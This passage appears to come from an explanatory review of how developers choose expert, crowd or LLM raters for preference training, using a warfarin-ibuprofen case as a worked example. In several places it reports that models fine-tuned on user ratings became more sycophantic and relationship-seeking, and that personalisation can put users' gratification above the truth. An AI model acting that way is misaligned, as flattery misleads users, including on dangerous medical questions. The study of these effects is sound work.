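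The participants who returned in 2025 talked to the pooled version, the personalised version, the original Llama and a version whose instructions included a description of the participant, without knowing which was which. After seeing one response from each, they chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the personalised version 5.8 points higher.

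Knowing who each rater was therefore added only about 1.5 points to the gain from pooling. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who pool their data, at least when they want to please people in ordinary conversation. We can infer little from this about pharmacists and lay raters, because a personalised model gives each person the answers they like, even when those answers are wrong.

The two fine-tuned models also behaved differently from the others. GPT-5.4 scored all the responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. Fine-tuning raised the scores for sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and encouraging an emotional bond) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. It lowered the score for willingness to take a clear position by 0.11. First responses from the fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, even though the models in the 2023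 study had been instructed to stay under 50 words to reduce the effect of length.

People rewarded most of these changes. Each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that they would choose it by 1.57, and much of the pooled version's advantage disappeared after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. With length held constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait suggests that greater specificity was worth about 2.2 points to the fine-tuned models, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. These associations don't prove cause, but they suggest that people liked the models at least as much for concrete, relevant answers as for flattery.

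Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on experts' ratings, so their experiment can't show whether experts would have rewarded flattery less. A psychologist might mark down a response that agrees too readily, or might enjoy it as much as anyone else when talking about their own life. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions, but the researchers worry that sycophancy and relationship-seeking could harm users over time.

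### The missing comparison of expert-trained and crowd-trained models

Training one reward model on experts' labels and another on crowdworkers' labels for the same comparisons would directly show how much the choice of raters matters. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreements between the two groups, but tests only LLM judges.

Several studies come close to comparing reward models trained on expert and lay judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues mixed MultiPref's expert and crowd labels at random, and Zhang and colleagues trained on labels that combined all the raters. *MedGUIDE* (2025) used a reward model trained on the judgments of six specialists in medicine and biology, who scored 500 multiple-choice questions on five clinical criteria. The reward model then scored the other 15,500, but no lay raters scored the same questions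 for comparison. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a language model played the expert, and its written comments let the model being trained learn from up to 20 times fewer expert judgments with little or no loss.

MultiPref already contains the labels for a first test of whether experts and crowdworkers produce different reward models. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of responses, so a researcher could train four reward models, each on one label per pair. If the two expert-trained models agreed with each other no more often than with the crowd-trained models, the choice of group would have made little difference. If they agreed with each other more often, tests with known correct answers could show which group's labels produced the more accurate reward model.

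The researcher should then train a language model against each reward model, since two reward models that score nearly all answers alike can still produce language models that behave differently. Even if all four language models behaved alike, labels from practising pharmacists might produce one that behaves differently, because MultiPref's raters counted as experts based on their education.

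## Which raters should judge which questions

Before choosing raters, a developer has to decide what the raters' judgments are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles (extension, evidence and authority), and the same click means something different in each.

### Three roles for a rater

Raters in the extension role apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They should answer as the designers would, so the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.

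Raters in the evidence role know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, or what a community wants or finds offensive. Designers would be unwise to ignore this evidence, but they can weigh it against other evidence.

Raters in the authority role decide the matter. The designers accept the result even if they think it is wrong, much as a government accepts the rulings of an independent agency it created. The roles lead to different choices when collecting data:

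| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Someone misread the policy, or the policy is unclear |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | At least one rater is wrong |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | People differ, and the developer should record how many are on each side |
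| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to write this? | The group needs a fair way to decide, such as a majority vote |

Authority is the hardest role for raters to fill. Coyne argues that they have it only if they represent the public as a group and the company agrees to follow their decisions, so being hired as a rater is not enough. The 20 or so crowdworkers who supplied most of Anthropic's 2022 data were not a representative sample, and neither are users who choose to click a feedback button.

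Extension and authority can't be combined, because a panel screened for agreement with the designers no longer represents the public. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund: people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts select jurors at random.

Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One contractor might take this as a request to apply company policy and another as a request for a personal opinion. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. A company can also use the confusion to avoid blame by saying that doctors or the public decided, even though its own staff wrote the rules and dismissed the dissenters.

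### What users know and what experts know

Users bear the consequences of the answers. A patient knows how much pain they are in, whether they understood an instruction and what they would risk for relief, while a pharmacist can only guess. Users also lack the professional habits that may lead trained readers to reject a story for breaking a rule its intended audience has never heard of.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the statements that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the statements, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter. Participants who asked for the truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33%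 rejected it.

An expert would struggle to guess such wishes. One participant was frustrated that a chatbot had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, a request in which a safety specialist might see only the hateful language the scene would require. Many participants also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a choice between two answers can't express. But the statements averaged only 40 words, so participants may also care about values they didn't mention.

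The main argument for using expert raters is that people who want a true answer can't necessarily recognise one. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The psychologist explained that patients who read such answers can arrive with a fixed and possibly mistaken idea of what is wrong. The person asking might find the same answer unusually helpful.

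Experts also know about harms too rare for individual users to notice. If an answer injures one reader in a thousand, the other 999 have no reason to complain, and the injured reader may never connect the injury with the answer. More ratings from satisfied users would not reveal the problem.

### Where the two sides part

Choosing raters is easy when everyone agrees on whether a question has an answer that doesn't depend on the user's wishes. Most people would want a pharmacist, not a vote, to settle a question about drug interactions, and would let patients decide which jokes they enjoy. Coyne would send questions about dosage to people who know the subject and questions about offensiveness to a sample of the community. Coyne would leave tone mostly to the company, because the model is its product, though someone who talks to the model every day might disagree.

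The difficult cases combine questions of fact with value judgments. When a chatbot takes an angry user's side against a partner, whether this damages the relationship is a question of fact, though a hard one to study, while whether the immediate comfort is worth that risk is a value judgment. If a therapist only picks the better answer overall, the developer can't tell which of these questions decided the choice.

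Knowing the fact doesn't always settle what a model should do either. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to discuss it. The question has a correct answer, but Coyne argues that the public should decide whether the chatbot gives it. A critic could reply that withholding a well-established fact is untruthful, and that no panel should be able to authorise it.

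The other disagreement is about who may override a user's preference. If a user chooses the friendly answer about ibuprofen without knowing about the bleeding risk, overriding that choice serves the user's own wish to stay well. If the user knows the risk and accepts it, an expert needs another reason to override the choice, such as danger to someone else. In PRISM, 18% of participants objected to an AI that tries to influence people, and some asked it to "leave the decision to the human".

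### Sending comparisons to different raters

Experts are too expensive for developers to ask them about everything. Szymanski and colleagues paid each expert $75 to judge 25 pairs of answers, or $3 a pair. That fee also covered two further questions about each pair and short explanations. Liu and colleagues estimate that the trained raters who worked on Skywork-Reward-V2 cost between $0.10 and $0.70 a pair. In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), seven practitioners said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

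Cheap raters can cost more than they seem to. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", crowdworkers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $69, but crowdworkers were still cheaper per correct label.

Routing tries to save money by sending only some comparisons to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe one method:

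1. A language model labels every pair of answers.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels, then checks how strongly its scores support each one.
3. The developer keeps the labels with strong support and reverses those that the scores contradict most strongly. People label a batch of the remaining doubtful pairs.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the improved data, counting each human label several times, and repeats the process.

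On Anthropic's 2022 dataset, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the data, or roughly 10,000 comparisons, the routed method reached 89.6% on new pairs. Adding the same number of human labels to randomly chosen comparisons barely helped.

However, the "human" labels used as the reference came from an altered set. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the 25% that it contradicted, assuming that most were mistakes. According to an LLM judge, a language model trained on the altered labels had a win rate of 55.7% against a baseline, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the originals. But a label that contradicts the general pattern may also come from a rater with relevant expertise, such as the only pharmacist in the pool. The altered labels are also easier for another reward model to predict,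 because a reward model helped to produce them.

Routing can also use disagreement between language models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label remarks from tutoring sessions and measured their disagreement as:

disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose each label and n is the number of models. Experts then spent a few hours labelling disputed remarks and explaining their reasons, and a language model used their labels and explanations to rewrite the labelling rules. With the new rules, the models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% under rules that experts had refined over six months. The labels were for teaching strategies, not preferences, but the result suggests that a little expert time can help a lot when it is spent on disputed cases.

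This approach misses mistakes that all the models make. If six models choose between two answers, an even split gives a disagreement of 0.39, a five-to-one split gives 0.25, and a unanimous choice gives 0. If all six prefer the friendly advice about ibuprofen, a pharmacist never sees that comparison.

A developer can reduce this risk by sending every question about medication to pharmacists, however confident the models are, and by having experts check a random sample of the rest. If 1% of the labels the models are confident about are dangerously wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and checking it would cost $900 at $3 per label. The experts should not see the model's choice first, because crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) were swayed by a language model's suggestions, though the study did not test whether experts resist them better. *The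 Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system for online shopping data, recommends recalibrating the routing rule for each new pair of models.

### When a language model can replace the expert

Current models sometimes agree with experts well enough to take over part of their work. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, on which the experts also agreed least. In the news-summary study by Haldar and colleagues, both LLM judges' ratings of coherence, consistency and relevance were much closer to the experts' ratings than the crowdworkers' were. A developer who wants expert-like ratings on such tasks may therefore do better with a language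 model than with cheap human raters.

LLM judges look less promising in medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they generally agreed with specialists about which AI model was best, but not about the order of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the closer matches, but their rankings had average correlations of only 0.47 and 0.27 with the specialists' rankings. The LLM judges also reported larger differences between models than the specialists did.

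Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a cheap judge model decide only when it is confident and pass other comparisons to a stronger model. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, this guaranteed more than 80% agreement with human raters while covering almost 80% of the comparisons. But the guarantee is only as good as the raters' judgment, and Arena's visitors may all miss the same drug interaction.

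*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether a language model can replace human raters. The test gives the model an allowance for being cheaper, and the paper suggests 0.2 when the model would replace trusted experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The allowance is therefore largest where human labour costs the most. That is reasonable for sorting research papers, but less so for questions about drugs, where mistakes can do serious harm. The paper lists the harm from mistakes among the reasons to adjust the allowance.

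### Asking experts and users different questions

A developer can split each comparison into separate questions for different pools of raters, instead of choosing one pool to judge everything. Pharmacists would judge whether an answer contains anything false or dangerous, and users would judge whether they could understand and act on it. Afolabi and colleagues divided their medical ratings in roughly this way.

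The aspect questions in Szymanski and colleagues' study also suggest that "better" combines several judgments. GPT-4 agreed with psychologists 80% of the time about accuracy but only 60% about which answer was better overall. When the researchers told it to act as an expert, its agreement with the psychologists about clarity fell from 70% to 40%. Each category seems to include only about ten questions, so differences smaller than these mean little. Lay users answered only the overall question, so the study doesn't test whether dividing the questions among raters helps.

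If the question is split between two pools of raters, the developer has to pay both and combine their judgments. Suppose pharmacists choose the answer with a warning about ibuprofen 80% of the time, while users choose the friendly answer 90% of the time. Separate reward models trained on these choices would score the warning 1.39 points higher for safety and 2.20 points lower for appeal. With a simple average, the friendly answer scores 0.41 points higher overall. The warning scores higher only if the pharmacists' score gets more than 61% of the weight, and that threshold would rise if users preferred the friendly answer even more strongly.

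A veto avoids the problem, because users only compare answers that the pharmacists have passed. But the developer still has to decide how many objections are enough. Suppose each of three pharmacists independently catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones:

| Rule | Dangerous answers rejected | Safe answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one pharmacist objects | 99% | 27% |
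| At least two object | 90% | 3% |

The stricter rule may be right for drug interactions but would make a chatbot needlessly cautious about headaches. Asking pharmacists to name a specific error should reduce false alarms, since general unease would no longer be enough. Coyne favours collecting data separately for separate qualities, but admits that this doesn't determine how to weigh the results, and suggests asking which of the three roles should decide that too.

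### Separate models for different groups

Another design, described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), trains a separate reward model for each segment of the population. Training one for each user would take far more data than most users supply. Some methods therefore assume that each person's tastes are a mixture of a few common ones, and estimate that mixture from a handful of choices.

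A rater's group predicts their preferences only roughly. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may supply too little data. Expertise is harder to estimate from the labels when raters have only two options, as they usually do in preference data. The method in *REALM* (2026) ranked raters correctly by reliability in all 15 of its tests, but on a task with two options it estimated one rater's reliability at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9.

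Even with a perfect set of group models, the developer still has to decide how to use them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose judgments define success. Letting each user pick a model works much better for writing short stories than for answering questions about drug interactions.

Tailoring a model more closely to its users risks sycophancy. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that the methods used to do this can also lead the model to put users' gratification above the truth. Halpern and colleagues add that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small number of reward models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset of diverse preferences but does not recommend that models satisfy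 all of them, and suggests personalisation within limits.

### Adapting the answer to the user's expertise

Some disagreements between experts and lay users disappear if each gets a different version of the same answer. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tested this with 40 students, who used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. The system uses the wording of each question and the person's typing, such as pauses and corrections, to estimate how much they know about it. It then adjusts the detail and vocabulary of the answer.

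In a follow-up, 16 of the students returned and rated three answers to each of their earlier questions, 522 in all. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.59 for ordinary answers, 3.98 for answers adapted to the system's estimate of the students' expertise and 4.01 for answers adapted to the students' own account of it. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but both scored clearly higher than the ordinary answers.

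Recording keystrokes raises privacy concerns and may disadvantage people with motor impairments. It also adds fairly little accuracy. On a five-level expertise scale, the average error was 0.40 with typing data and 0.49 with the wording alone. Both figures rely on the same student's self-reported expertise on ten earlier questions, and the system did worse without that history.

Park and colleagues measured satisfaction, so the students may have preferred the adapted answers without learning more from them. In medicine, misjudging a user's expertise could be dangerous. A layperson who writes confidently and uses the word "anticoagulant" might get a technical answer that assumes they already know about the bleeding risk. Developers should therefore have the model give the same warnings regardless of expertise and adapt only how it explains them.

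### A patient's question, judged piece by piece

Suppose a developer is collecting feedback on answers to the patient who takes warfarin and wants ibuprofen for back pain. The judgments could be divided like this:

| Question about the answer | Who judges it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Does it describe the bleeding risk correctly? | Pharmacists | Evidence about a fact |
| Can a patient tell what to do next? | People who take blood thinners | Evidence about users' needs |
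| Should it sound chatty or plain? | Raters trained in the company's style | Extension |
| How much should it help someone who knows the risk and wants to go ahead? | A representative panel, advised by pharmacists and patients | Authority |

Two pharmacists would first check each answer independently, and a third would settle any disagreement after looking at the published evidence. Answers that omit the interaction would go no further. Patients would then compare the rest. They would also explain in their own words what they would do next, because people can find an answer clear and still misunderstand it.

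Where possible, patient raters should be real patients. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of research on empathy, notes that the studies it covers relied on proxies instead of the patients receiving care. But patients can't judge everything. The survey form in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) includes questions about whether the chatbot was polite and whether it was honest, and patients are much better placed to judge its politeness than its honesty.

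It also helps to ask raters again later. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), 84% of surveyed users called a health chatbot very helpful. Yet patients with access to it reported less smooth communication with their doctors and less intention to follow their advice, although their observable behaviour hardly changed. They may have expected more explanation from the doctor, which would not necessarily be bad. A rating given straight after the chat would not capture how patients later responded to their doctors.

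If the patients prefer an answer that the pharmacists rejected, the developer should tell the patients about the interaction and ask again. If they change their minds, the pharmacists' rejection stands with the patients' agreement. If they still dislike the approved answer because it frightens them, the developer should have it rewritten in a calmer tone and return it to the pharmacists, who check only that the warning is still there.

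A few patients may understand the risk and want the ibuprofen anyway, because nothing else has worked. The pharmacists can insist that the answer state the danger, and can say which safer painkillers a doctor might consider. But their training doesn't qualify them to decide how much pain another person should put up with. The panel should decide how far the chatbot should help such patients, and it would have no real authority unless the company accepted its decision.
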